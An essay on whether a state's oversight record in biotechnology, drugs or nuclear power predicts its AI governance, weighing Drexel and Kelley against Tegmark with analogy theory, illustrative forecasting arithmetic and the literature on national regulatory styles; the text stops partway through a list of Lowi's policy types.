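# Does a government's record in one technology predict how it will govern another?

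## The question and two opposite answers

Governments have long regulated technologies that can hurt many people, such as drugs, aircraft, nuclear reactors and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Most rules for advanced artificial intelligence are a few years old at most, so people who want to know how a state will govern AI often look at how it governed an older technology, usually biotechnology. For example, a government deciding whether to sign an agreement on AI wants to know if the other side would keep it, and one deciding whether to restrict exports wants to know if a rival's companies are careless.

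Such a forecast starts from an oversight record, meaning what outsiders know a government has done to regulate a technology, enforce its rules and keep its treaties on it. That technology is the source technology, and the one whose governance is being predicted, here AI, is the target technology. The forecast's accuracy depends on carry-over, the degree to which a state's conduct in one field predicts its conduct in another. A bad record in biotechnology is a real warning about AI if carry-over is high, but irrelevant to AI if there is none.

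### A pessimistic forecast and an optimistic one

Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley (2023), in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, forecast trouble. Both were researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and their essay, which Foreign Affairs published in May 2023, holds that the danger of AI accidents "is most severe in China". They mean unintended harm on a large scale, such as a market crash that trading systems set off by reacting to one another. China's deliberate use of AI for surveillance is a separate complaint of theirs. Their case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

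1. Chinese officials and technology firms accept hazards that would worry their American counterparts.
2. The Communist Party suppresses news of disasters, so the public cannot demand safer practice and the government does not have to learn.
3. Beijing is in a hurry to lead the world in AI, and its hurry has ended in disaster before.
4. When something does go wrong, officials hide it to protect their careers, and the delay makes it worse.
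5. So a serious AI accident is likelier in China than elsewhere, and the government would handle it badly.

Nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI. Drexel and Kelley illustrate the appetite for risk with He Jiankui, the scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Their examples of forgetting, which they call disaster amnesia, are toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011. They say each disaster led to scapegoating and highly publicized reforms but did little for public safety, and that the authorities buried the wreckage of the train. They illustrate the harm done by haste with the famine of the Great Leap Forward and a rocket that fell on a Chinese town in 1996, during a rush into the satellite-launch business. Their examples of concealment are contaminated blood in the 1990s, SARS in 2002 and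 COVID-19.

Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, reasons from other technologies too and ends up hopeful. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He was writing against the "entente" strategy, the proposal that a coalition of democracies should race ahead of China in AI and then bargain from strength. His alternative rests on a distinction between tool AI, which people can control and which helps them reach specific goals, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human and which nobody yet knows how to control. His argument runs:

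1. The United States, China and virtually every other country have set safety standards for drugs, aircraft and other tools.
2. They did so out of national self-interest and not as a favour to anyone.
3. The risks of AI tools are of a kind that such standards can manage, and an AGI outside human control would ruin the country that built it along with everyone else.
4. American AI lacks standards because the technology is new and regulators have "not yet had time to catch up", not because the country dislikes standards.
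5. So each country has good reason to set AI standards for itself, and coordination between countries will probably follow.

Tegmark bases the last step on history too. He points out that once national standards for drugs and aircraft existed, regulators found it useful to consult their foreign peers and harmonise their rules, partly because that made exports easier. He wants AI standards to be quantitative, like existing ones. A firm seeking approval for a jet engine must quantify its failure rate, and the builder of a reactor must quantify the risk of a meltdown. If an AGI's makers could not provide such a figure, it would stay off the market, like a drug awaiting approval.

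Tegmark's conclusion is weaker than the optimism around it. He calls it "logical" for countries to adopt AI standards, which is as much advice as prediction, and he uses "likely" only for the coordination that would follow. Still, the drug and aircraft examples would serve no purpose in his argument unless they made it more believable that the two governments will act.

### The premise both arguments leave out

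Both lists are incomplete without the premise that what a state did about the source technology is a good guide to what it will do about AI.

Drexel and Kelley's argument depends on an unstated assumption that a government's record in one technology carries over to another. Without it, they have little evidence besides an opinion poll and a government target. The poll, which Ipsos published in 2022, found that nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 per cent of Americans. The target is to make China the world's premier centre of AI innovation by 2030. Both concern AI directly, but they show optimism and ambition, not negligence. For evidence of negligence, Drexel and Kelley rely on the gene-edited babies and the epidemics. They come closest to defending the assumption when they remark that autocracies struggle to notice bad news early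 and that there is "no reason to expect anything different" with AI.

Without the record on drugs and aircraft, Tegmark's argument is only that standards would be in each country's interest. States do not always act on their interests, and that record is his evidence that they do so on safety.

The two arguments assume slightly different things carry over from one technology to another. Drexel and Kelley assume a habit persists, because an official who fears for his post will withhold bad news whether it concerns a virus or a software failure. Tegmark assumes a motive persists and that AI will prompt it as drugs did. His assumption is bigger than it looks, because a country that tests its medicines carefully does not give a military advantage to a neighbour that tests them less, whereas the fear of falling behind is the main argument governments hear against regulating AI. Tegmark replies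 that nobody wins a race to uncontrollable AGI. But that reply depends on governments believing him about AGI, and their record of regulating drugs cannot show whether they will.

Both sides also picked their cases. Every Chinese episode that Drexel and Kelley offer as evidence of habit is a failure, and each of Tegmark's examples is a standard that exists. Food appears on both lists, with Tegmark counting restaurant inspections among the ordinary safety rules that countries adopt and Drexel and Kelley counting the infant formula among China's disasters. These examples don't contradict each other, because China had food-safety law in 2008 and the formula reached the shops anyway. A government's "record" can mean the rules it has, which Tegmark looks at, or whether anybody applies them, which Drexel and Kelley look at.

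### Four kinds of conduct

A forecast based on a state's record should specify which of four kinds of conduct it covers. The first is writing domestic rules, which includes passing laws, setting standards and requiring licences. This is the easiest kind to observe, because governments publish their rules, and probably the easiest to do. The second is enforcing those rules on firms and scientists, which takes inspectors, courts and a willingness to punish people who may be well connected or useful to the economy. The third is keeping treaties, which involves diplomats and often the armed forces. This is usually called compliance, meaning doing what a rule or treaty requires, whatever the motive. The fourth is running concealed state programmes, in which the government secretly does what it has banned or promised not to do. These enter the record only if somebody discovers them, so a clean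 record depends partly on how likely a breach was to be discovered.

Different people do these things, under different pressures, so there is no obvious reason for a state to be equally good at all of them. Drexel and Kelley write that after SARS, China invested $850 million in public-health mechanisms designed to prevent another cover-up. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the government followed a path similar to the one it took with SARS, and critical weeks passed before it acknowledged on 20 January 2020 that the disease spread between people. An observer who judged China in 2018 by the system it had built would have rated it well, but that rating would have been a poor guide to what officials did with the system a year later. Good rules did not predict good conduct here, even within the same state and field, and predicting conduct in one field from rules in another assumes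 a good deal more.

The gap between a government's rules and its penalties can be deliberate. At US senator Bernie Sanders's panel in late April 2026, Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, described an approach of regulating quickly, accepting gaps and patching them later. According to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, he added that this approach avoids heavy punishment where punishment may not work, unless there is a clear danger to the public interest. Counting the rules of a government that followed this policy would suggest more active regulation than counting its penalties.

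Forecasters rely heavily on two agreements for the treaty part of the record. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins for use as weapons. It permits medical and defensive research, so the same work can be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose and the quantities involved.

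The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five undertake to pursue disarmament. All other members get access to civilian nuclear technology, but they promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a body in Vienna linked to the United Nations.

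Such checks are a form of verification, which means using inspection, measurement or intelligence to establish whether a state is keeping an agreement. The agency's staff measure nuclear material, seal it, monitor it with cameras and compare what they find with the state's accounts. For missiles and test sites, governments also use satellites and seismometers. There is less to measure in biology, because equipment that makes vaccines can also grow an agent for a weapon.

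A clean record therefore means different things under the two treaties. Passing nuclear inspections shows how a state behaves when it is being monitored. But a state with no known breach of the biological convention may have complied with it, or may have broken it undetected because nobody inspected.

### Whether the three have changed their minds

Drexel and Kelley repeated their case soon after the essay appeared, in a conversation that Joe Webster published as *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*. Kelley called China a hotbed for AI catastrophe, much as the Soviet Union had been for nuclear catastrophe, and wondered whether China's support for international standards was only for show. Drexel said one probably should not expect China to abide by norms on AI without "really solid verification". These remarks extend the argument from accidents at home to promises abroad, but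 the gene-edited babies are very little evidence of whether China would keep such promises.

Drexel and Kelley also anticipated the objection that China regulates AI more readily than America does. They replied that much of this legislation aims only to keep companies obedient to the government and able to compete with Western ones, and to suppress information that threatens the regime. They may well be right about the motive, but a rule written to control firms can still make their products safer. A forecaster who sets aside what a government has done about AI in favour of what it did about milk powder also needs a strong reason to trust the older evidence more.

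Drexel has not withdrawn any of this. His 2025 report for CNAS still refers to China's "more dangerous AI safety culture", and in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) he again rates American companies above Chinese ones for their attention to safety, though he calls much of the American effort window dressing. But the 2026 essay leaves out the disasters and adds an argument that Tegmark could have made. Drexel writes that the United States and the Soviet Union came to see that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons served them both, and built treaties and inspections together while they continued to compete. He thinks something similar could emerge for parts of AI. The two positions are compatible, since a government can be careless with its own laboratories and still keep an agreement with a rival. He also remarks that nobody in 1945 could have predicted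 the particular controls that followed, a caution that applies to forecasts based on governments' records, including his own.

Tegmark has kept his conclusion but changed much of his support for it. He told Davies (2024), in *Elon Musk could calm the AI arms race*, that Elon Musk's influence on Donald Trump could lead to more AI safety standards. That hope depends on one adviser, not on America's history of regulating drugs. By 2026 his evidence about China came from AI itself. In TechCrunch's *The trap Anthropic built for itself* (2026), he argued that Beijing was moving to ban AI companions because it thought they harmed Chinese youth, and that a party so fond of control would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. The first claim was premature. According to Pekingnology, the measures that Zeng Yi, a Beijing AI researcher, described at the Sanders panel a few weeks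 later restrict how closely such services may bond with children, which is well short of an outright ban. Even so, this is better evidence than aircraft standards, because it doesn't assume that a government will treat AI as it treated another technology.

His account of the United States has shifted further. In 2024 he treated the missing standards as a matter of time. In the TechCrunch interview he blamed the companies, which he said had lobbied successfully against binding rules and had more lobbyists than the fossil-fuel, drug and arms industries combined. As a result, he said, AI in America was less regulated than sandwiches. If he is right, this weakens premise 4 of his original argument. A country with one of the world's best-known drug regulators would have held back on regulating AI because of the politics of one industry, and its record with drugs would not have predicted this.

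The argument from self-interest can also be made without the older technologies. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, argues that each country will probably make the important decisions internally, and that both governments will reduce AI's risks for their own security, whatever the other does. It argues that binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably not possible for now. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said on 20 November 2026 that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, though China's own short record of their meeting adds little detail.

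## How much one record can shift a forecast

Drexel and Kelley argue by analogy from epidemics to AI, and Tegmark argues by analogy from drugs and aircraft to AI. Philosophers have a fairly good account of when an analogy is worth taking seriously, but a forecaster can't use it to decide whether to move from 50 per cent to 55 or to 90. That takes some statistics, and a single record justifies only a modest shift unless states are very consistent.

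### Which likenesses count

The bare form of the argument is simple. Two things are alike in some known ways, one of them has a further feature, and so the other probably has it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an article by the philosopher Paul Bartha, Mary Hesse set such arguments out in the 1960s as tables, with the source in one column and the target in another. Drexel and Kelley's argument about concealment would look like this:

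| | Source: China and epidemics | Target: China and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | The Communist Party controls the press | The same |
| Known likeness | Bad news can end an official's career | The same |
| Known difference | Doctors and local officials see an outbreak first | A company's engineers usually see a failure first |
| Inference | Officials concealed SARS | Officials would conceal an AI accident |

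Hesse separated the relations across the rows of such a table, which show how alike the two cases are, from the relations down each column, which show how the facts of one case are connected. For example, a column can show how fear for their career leads an official to hold back a report.

Counting matches is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, though most people do it. John Stuart Mill proposed that if two things agree in nine properties out of ten, there is a 0.9 probability that they agree in the next. But nobody can say how many properties a thing has, and whoever presents the analogy chooses which to list. Some matches are also irrelevant. "Has the same colour as" follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as", but the fact that swans of the same colour often gather in groups is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so. A match can even count against the conclusion.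 Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some support to the idea of life on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica, but it was a better candidate for life then because cold makes life less likely.

Hesse therefore set three conditions. The two cases must share observable similarities, those similarities must be causally connected in the source to the feature being inferred, and no known difference may remove anything essential to that connection. Bartha considers this too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed that pointed rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction, but his argument was still good. Bartha keeps two looser requirements. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the source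 between the similarities and the feature being inferred. The second, potential for generalization, is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference known.

The argument about concealment easily meets the first requirement, since an official's fear of dismissal explains why he would hide an outbreak. It meets the second less well. If a company's engineers are the first to see an AI system fail, the company decides first whether to hide the failure, and a company in California has much the same motive to hide it. The argument would still be a reason to expect concealment in China, but not to think China is worse than other places. Tegmark's argument also has trouble meeting the second requirement, because the military rivalry over AI has no counterpart in drug regulation.

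Even an analogy that passes both tests supports only a limited conclusion. Bartha argues that such analogies make a claim plausible enough to investigate, but he does not say how probable they make it. The philosopher John Norton doubts that any general rule could determine that probability. He thinks each analogy depends on particular facts about the two things compared, which someone has to find. In a reply to Norton, Bartha (2020) agreed that no universal formula for analogy exists. For governments, the fact to find is how much of their approach to one technology carries over to another.

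### The arithmetic of a record

Suppose somebody scored every state on how well it governed each of several technologies. Each score is then the sum of four parts:

conduct = average + state effect + technology effect + remainder

The average is taken over all states and technologies. The technology effect accounts for some technologies, perhaps aircraft, being easier to govern well everywhere. The state effect is the part of a government's conduct that stays the same across technologies. The remainder is specific to one state and one technology, and might come from a powerful drug lobby or a minister with an interest in reactors.

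Psychologists divide up test results in this way using generalizability theory. *A Multivariate Generalizability Theory Approach to College Students' Evaluation of Teaching* describes the simplest design, in which every person answers every item. Here, the people are replaced by states and the items by technologies. The theory treats the items as a sample from all those the tester could have used. That is a demanding assumption for technologies, because forecasters do not pick them at random and many states have never had a nuclear reactor to regulate. *Cross-cultural validation of the stroke riskometer using generalizability theory* adds a term for the country to those for the person and the item, along with terms for their combinations. A study of governments would probably benefit from a term for the period, since a state's conduct can change with its leaders.

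To separate a state's performance from the effect of the technology itself, a forecast should use how much better or worse the state did than other states with the same technology. A list of Chinese accidents doesn't show this difference without a comparison to other countries' accidents in the same fields.

Scores will still differ after that, partly because some states are better at governing in general and partly because of the remainders. Statisticians measure such spread as variance. Let r be the state effect's share of the variance that is left. If r is 1, a state behaves equally well or badly everywhere, and if r is 0, its past conduct elsewhere is useless as a guide. For a state with records in k past technologies, the forecast for a new one should move by this fraction of the state's average deviation:

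k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

A single bad record may mean that the state is careless in general or that something went wrong in that one field. With one record, a forecaster should attribute a fraction r of the deviation to the state. With several, the remainders partly cancel when averaged. If the total variance is 1, averaging k records leaves the variance from the state effect at r but shrinks the variance from the remainders from 1 − r to (1 − r)/k. The state effect then accounts for r/(r + (1 − r)/k) of the average's variance, and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the formula above. Insurers do a similar calculation to decide how far a customer's own claims should change the premium.

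Suppose the correlation between a state's scores in any two technologies is 0.2, a figure chosen for illustration, not measured. Suppose also that the average state scores 60 out of 100 on biotechnology and 40 on AI, and that one state scores 30 on biotechnology, 30 points below average. That record lowers the forecast for the state's AI score by a fifth of the shortfall, or 6 points, so the best guess is 34, rather than the 10 it would be if the whole shortfall carried over. If the state had records in five technologies and fell 30 points short on average, the forecast would drop by about 56 per cent of the shortfall, to roughly 23.

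These are best guesses with a lot of room for error. In the same illustration, one record accounts for only 4 per cent of the variance in how states will behave on the new technology, and five records account for 11 per cent. An unlimited number would account for 20 per cent, because records carry information only about the state effect. The rest depends on the politics of AI in each country. The value of r may also differ between kinds of conduct. States might be fairly consistent in writing rules but much less so in keeping treaties. Only comparisons across many states and fields can settle how large r is.

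### When the record is a yes or a no

A forecaster usually has no score for a state's treaty record and knows only that the state seems to have complied with an agreement or that it did not. The forecaster wants to estimate the chance that the state would comply with an agreement on AI. The likelihood ratio is the tool for this. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

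Suppose, again for illustration, that 80 per cent of the states that will comply on AI complied on biotechnology, and that 60 per cent of the states that will not comply on AI also complied on biotechnology. The likelihood ratio of a good record is 80/60, or 1.33. A forecaster who starts at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 1.33 gives odds of 4 to 3, which is a probability of 57 per cent.

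So a record that looks reassuring raises the forecast by only seven percentage points, because 60 per cent of the states that will break their word on AI also have one. That 60 per cent would include any states whose breaches nobody detected. A bad record shifts the forecast more, because bad records are rarer in this example. Only 20 per cent of the future compliers have one, against 40 per cent of the others, so the ratio is 0.5 and the forecast falls from 50 per cent to 33.

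These invented figures imply about as much carry-over as the earlier ones. The correlation between complying in one field and complying in the other is about 0.22 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect match). A forecaster who would raise the estimate from 50 per cent to 90 because of a biotechnology record is assuming far more carry-over. That shift requires a likelihood ratio of 9, which would hold if, for instance, 90 per cent of future compliers had a good record and only 10 per cent of the others did.

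The starting figure can also mislead, because it may already reflect the government's record. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evidence cannot raise a probability that already takes it into account. Anyone who follows Chinese politics knew about SARS and COVID-19 before being asked about AI. If that knowledge has already lowered their estimate to 50 per cent, lowering it again for the same epidemics counts them twice.

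### Records that overlap

The formula for several records assumes that the remainders are independent, meaning that once the state effect is known, what went wrong in one field doesn't help predict what went wrong in another. This assumption often fails because the same ministry may oversee two technologies, or the industries behind them may be similar. Their remainders will then be alike, and the second record will partly repeat the information in the first.

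The table keeps r at 0.2 and shows how far the forecast should move if the remainders of the past technologies are independent, and how far if they have a correlation of 0.5 with one another but none with AI's remainder. All the figures are illustrative.

| Past technologies | Independent remainders | Remainders correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 29% |
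| 10 | 71% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 33% |

Five overlapping records provide less evidence than two independent ones, and no number of overlapping records can provide more than those two. A forecaster who counts dependent cases as separate overstates the evidence. The toxic toothpaste and the poisoned infant formula both got past Chinese product-safety controls about a year apart, so they are closer to one observation than to two. SARS and COVID-19 also overlap, because both tested how China reports outbreaks. Repetition makes it less likely that the first failure was a fluke, but it is stronger evidence about food safety or public health than about AI.

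The mistake causes even larger errors with likelihood ratios, because these are multiplied together. Five bad records with a ratio of 0.5 each would take a forecast from 50 per cent down to 3 per cent. If all five came from one underlying failure, the forecast should be 33 per cent, the same as for a single bad record. Even ratios from unrelated fields should not be multiplied like this. Multiplying is correct only if, among states that will behave the same way on AI, those with a bad record in one past field are no more likely to have a bad record in another. Any state effect breaks that condition, because a generally careless state collects bad records in every field, and some careless states will still comply on AI for reasons specific to AI.

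Likeness between the source technology and AI, on the other hand, helps. If their remainders have a correlation of 0.5, and r is still 0.2, one record should move the forecast by 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60 per cent of the deviation. That is slightly more than five records from unrelated fields would move it. One close precedent can therefore be more useful than many distant ones, but the forecaster has to show that it is close in the ways that affect how a government behaves. Biotechnology and AI may look alike to a scientist because both can do harm on a large scale, yet they may come under different ministries and have different lobbies and military uses.

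### Choosing the precedent to suit the conclusion

With r at 0.2, most of the variation in a state's record is between fields, so someone who wants a particular answer can usually find a field that supports it. If scores follow a bell curve and a state is exactly average overall, the worst of its records in five technologies will typically be worse than about 85 per cent of other states' records in the same technology. A critic could cite that record and an admirer could cite the best of the five to argue the opposite, and both records would be accurate.

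Writers on AI policy can choose among many earlier technologies for comparison. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI with nuclear technology as one of its three perspectives, and recommends outside audits, incident reports and export controls. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) looks at biotechnology and the internet, finds that their early rules were targeted and that the industries flourished, and recommends flexible regulation with input from industry. Both papers may be right about the history, but a reader who knew only which technologies each had picked could have guessed much of the advice.

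The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, along with the policies each tends to suggest. Calling AI a product points towards product-safety law, while calling it a strategic asset like nuclear weapons points towards races between states and the spread of weapons. Maas thinks analogies may be hard to avoid and does not want people to give them up, but he warns that putting one forward hides the fact that several are always available.

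Misleading comparisons are often unintentional. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, suspected that people find one analogy that supports the forecast they already have and then stop looking. One of their examples is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. The US Environmental Protection Agency approved it after comparing Eastport with only one other site, Milford Haven in Wales, which it judged the most similar. Milford Haven had not been running long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 a supertanker ran aground nearby and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

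*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004) tested a more structured way to forecast from analogies. Experts read short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, and were asked what happened next. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Some experts simply gave a forecast. Others first listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was and noted how it had turned out. The researchers then used the outcome of each expert's most similar analogy as that expert's forecast. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time, while the experts who simply gave a forecast were right 32 per cent of the time and the structured method 46 per cent. Forecasts from experts who thought of only one analogy were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who thought of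 two or more.

In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcomes of the analogies that expert had listed. Only a quarter of those forecasts were right, while the mechanical rule would have got 45 per cent right. Four ways of combining all the analogies scored about 40 per cent, less than relying on the closest one, which fits the arithmetic on close precedents.

Green and Armstrong tested only eight conflicts and did not assign experts to methods at random. People who can think of several analogies may simply be better forecasters. None of the eight questions was about how a government would regulate a technology. Still, the habit they recommend takes little effort. A forecaster can write down which technologies would be fair comparisons for AI, and why, before looking up how the state in question handled any of them.

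### What nuclear history can and cannot predict

Scholars of AI governance turn to nuclear technology more readily than to any other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history or theory to make recommendations about AI. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, found them by searching academic databases and the web, and left out pieces that mention the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory.

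She sorts them by the problem they address. Some study the years around the first atomic bomb. Toby Ord, for example, looks at how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project and concludes that a leading AI laboratory could not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. A second group is about rivalry between states. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt nuclear deterrence into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a bid for dominance because rivals could attack the infrastructure it depends on. Others consider international bodies, above all a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, or propose controlling advanced chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. The remaining works borrow from the safety rules for nuclear power. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold.

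Critics object that nuclear weapons and AI are too different. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is useful across the whole economy. Software is easy to copy and harder to detect than uranium, which inspectors can measure. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments ran the early nuclear programmes. There is also no agreement about AI's dangers to match the shock that followed Hiroshima.

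Hatz replies that much of this literature does not need the technologies to be alike. Writers can borrow concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, learn which approaches failed, and make bold proposals respectable by showing that serious people once made similar ones. It is also useful to find that an arrangement that worked for reactors does not suit AI. This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas, but it does not help a forecaster. None of these uses involves predicting what a particular government will do, and such a prediction does need the cases to be alike in the ways that matter.

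The review also illustrates both selection errors. Nuclear history contains more than one precedent. In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Later the same two governments backed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers Hatz covers, attributes the difference to circumstances. In his account, Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other. A writer who cites the plan will sound pessimistic about agreements on AI, and one who cites the treaty will sound hopeful, although the states and the technology are the same. The 43 works may also contain many separate ideas, but they all draw on a single history. Several acknowledge this and warn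 that one case cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

### Counting the technologies nobody built

The obvious way to avoid cherry-picking cases is to count all of them. Matthijs Maas has tried to do this for technological restraint, or decisions to delay or give up a technology, and his work shows how hard it is. His long list of candidate cases includes radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned them even though an attempt at a treaty ban had failed. The United States also gave up nuclear-powered aircraft. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered never produced a weapon, and Soviet officials cancelled an early version of the internet.

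Maas thinks even a long list of abandoned technologies probably leaves out many cases. People remember the weapons that states built and the arms-control talks that failed, but projects dropped at the planning stage get little attention, if anyone recorded them at all. The recorded cases are also open to reinterpretation. Sometimes a state abandons a technology only because it would never have worked, and would otherwise have raced to build it. In hindsight, it is easy to explain other cases the same way, even when the reason was cost or a dispute between departments. Maas sees real concern about danger, treaties or public opinion in only a few cases.

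Whether a case belongs in an oversight record depends on the government's motive. If a government drops a weapon because it is too expensive, that is not evidence of how it handles risk, and the same government could well go ahead with AI, which makes money. We also can't tell from Maas's list how often states hold back, because he set out to find cases of restraint and nobody knows how many dangerous technologies states have seriously considered.

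Maas cautiously concludes that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint than the famous failures suggest. That seems fair as a correction to memory, but secret programmes are also missing from the history, and finding more of them would justify less optimism. Maas also doubts that the precedents transfer easily to AI. Past restraint tended to occur when a project needed years of work before it produced results, had no profitable uses along the way, and belonged to a single institution that could shut it down. AI has many competing developers and products on sale at every stage.

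## National habits of regulation or the politics of each technology

Maas's doubts about restraint concern the technology, while Drexel and Kelley's forecast concerns the country. Long before anyone had to regulate AI, political scientists argued over which matters more, and Freeman (1985) set out the two positions in *National Styles and Policy Sectors*.

One view holds that each country's policymakers develop lasting, characteristic ways of dealing with public problems. A national regulatory style is a country's lasting way of making and enforcing rules, said to appear in many fields. The other view holds that the nature of an issue produces the politics around it, so countries will deal with drugs, for example, in similar ways whatever their traditions. A policy sector is a field with its own interests, agencies and politics. If the first view is right, the state effect is large and a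 country's biotechnology record helps forecast how it will govern AI. If the second is right, most of the variation comes from the technology and the record helps little.

### Courts, civil servants and trust

In *Policy Styles in Western Europe* (1982), the political scientist Jeremy Richardson and his colleagues distinguished national styles by whether a government anticipates problems or reacts to them, and whether it seeks agreement or imposes its decisions. They attributed these styles mostly to routine. Ministries deal with the same groups year after year, settle into standard procedures, and apply those procedures to new problems. Later writers added more dimensions. Levi-Faur's *Comparative Research Designs in the Study of Regulation* (2003) lists several from the work of Frans van Waarden, including whether officials apply rules to the letter or pragmatically and whether they treat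 firms as adversaries or partners.

David Vogel's *National Styles of Regulation* (1986) compares how Britain and the United States controlled pollution. Kagan (1988) reviews its findings in *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*. Congress wrote long statutes with fixed deadlines and fines of up to $25,000 a day. American agencies published draft rules and often had to hold hearings and defend the final rules in court. British statutes were short and vague, and the Alkali Inspectorate, Britain's main air-pollution agency, settled its limits in private talks with industry. British regulators almost never prosecuted. None of the scores of executives Vogel interviewed in Britain could name a time when regulators had required something the firm thought unreasonable.

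Vogel traces the difference to the standing of business. British industrialists deferred to a respected civil service, and the public did not especially distrust large companies. American executives looked down on civil servants, while the public doubted that officials could resist corporate pressure. American environmentalists therefore wanted strict penalties for companies and wanted to use lawsuits to monitor the regulators. In 1983 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency lost her job after Congress learned, among other things, that her officials had let Dow Chemical suggest changes to a draft report on its own dioxin pollution. Vogel remarks that Parliament would have criticised a British official for not consulting the company.

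If this is a national style, it should also appear outside pollution control, and Vogel found the same American formality in studies of workplace safety, drug testing, banking and securities. Kagan adds schools and police searches to the list. Neither has anything to do with big business, which suggests to him that distrust of companies is too narrow an explanation.

Despite the countries' different styles, Vogel found no clear evidence that one country's environmental policies worked better than the other's. Someone who knew the American style could have predicted lawsuits over a new technology, but not how safe the technology would be.

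Kagan also describes large differences within the United States. Inspectors from one federal agency enforced the same strip-mining law strictly in the Appalachians and far more leniently on the western plains. The western mines belonged to a few large corporations that employed their own environmental specialists and received regular visits from inspectors. A study of 91 Australian agencies found a similar pattern, in which agencies were most likely to prosecute when they oversaw many kinds of small firms and seldom met them. By that reasoning, a regulator dealing with a handful of large AI companies would tend to negotiate, even in the United States.

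### Who decides what a new organism is

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, looks for national styles within biotechnology. Her book *Designs on Nature* describes "civic epistemologies", the settled ways a country's public tests claims to knowledge. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005), an article from the same research, compares how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops.

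In her account, Americans let the market try new technologies and leave courts to settle complaints. Private fertility clinics decided which embryo tests to sell. A 1986 White House policy treated genetic modification as an extension of older breeding techniques, so existing product laws were enough. Britain trusts expert bodies to judge case by case. A 1990 law created an authority to license every fertility clinic and allowed research on embryos up to about 14 days old. Germany prefers a clear statute. To prevent disputes over spare embryos, its 1990 law required doctors to implant every embryo they created, with a maximum of three.

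Even within biotechnology, a country's strictness in one area did not carry over to another. Britain had Europe's most permissive policy on embryonic stem cells but was the most reluctant of the three countries to accept modified crops. The US government restricted funds for stem-cell research, while American farmers grew about two-thirds of the world's modified crops. Jasanoff claims that each country's method stayed the same, and this fits most of her cases. But she attributes the American restrictions on stem cells to President George W. Bush's need to keep anti-abortion voters, an explanation based on the politics of one issue.

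A country's regulatory style can also change. In 1996 the British public learned that government experts had wrongly predicted that "mad cow" disease would not spread to people, and had hidden their uncertainty. The public stopped trusting such experts on genetically modified food, and the government responded with a broader advisory commission and a national debate. Countries also don't always act in keeping with their style. In 2004, as Germany was preparing a public register of modified crops, state authorities admitted that such crops were growing on 29 secret plots.

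Jasanoff's cases all involve reproduction or genetics, so they cannot show whether these habits extend to software. The stated reasons for a policy may not help much either. *Regulatory diversity*, a review of her book in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that policymakers in every jurisdiction claimed the authority of science for whatever they had chosen to do.

### How an issue makes its own politics

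"Policies determine politics" is the starting assumption of Lowi (1972), in *Four Systems of Policy, Politics, and Choice*. Theodore Lowi, an American political scientist, classified policies by how the government coerces people. Coercion can be immediate or remote, and it can act on individual conduct or on the surroundings in which people act. This gives four types:

- Distributive policy, such as subsidies and tariffs, is remote and individual.
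- Regulatory policy, such as a ban on fraudulent advertising, is immediate and individual.
- Redistributive policy, such as a progressive income tax, is immediate and works through the surroundings.
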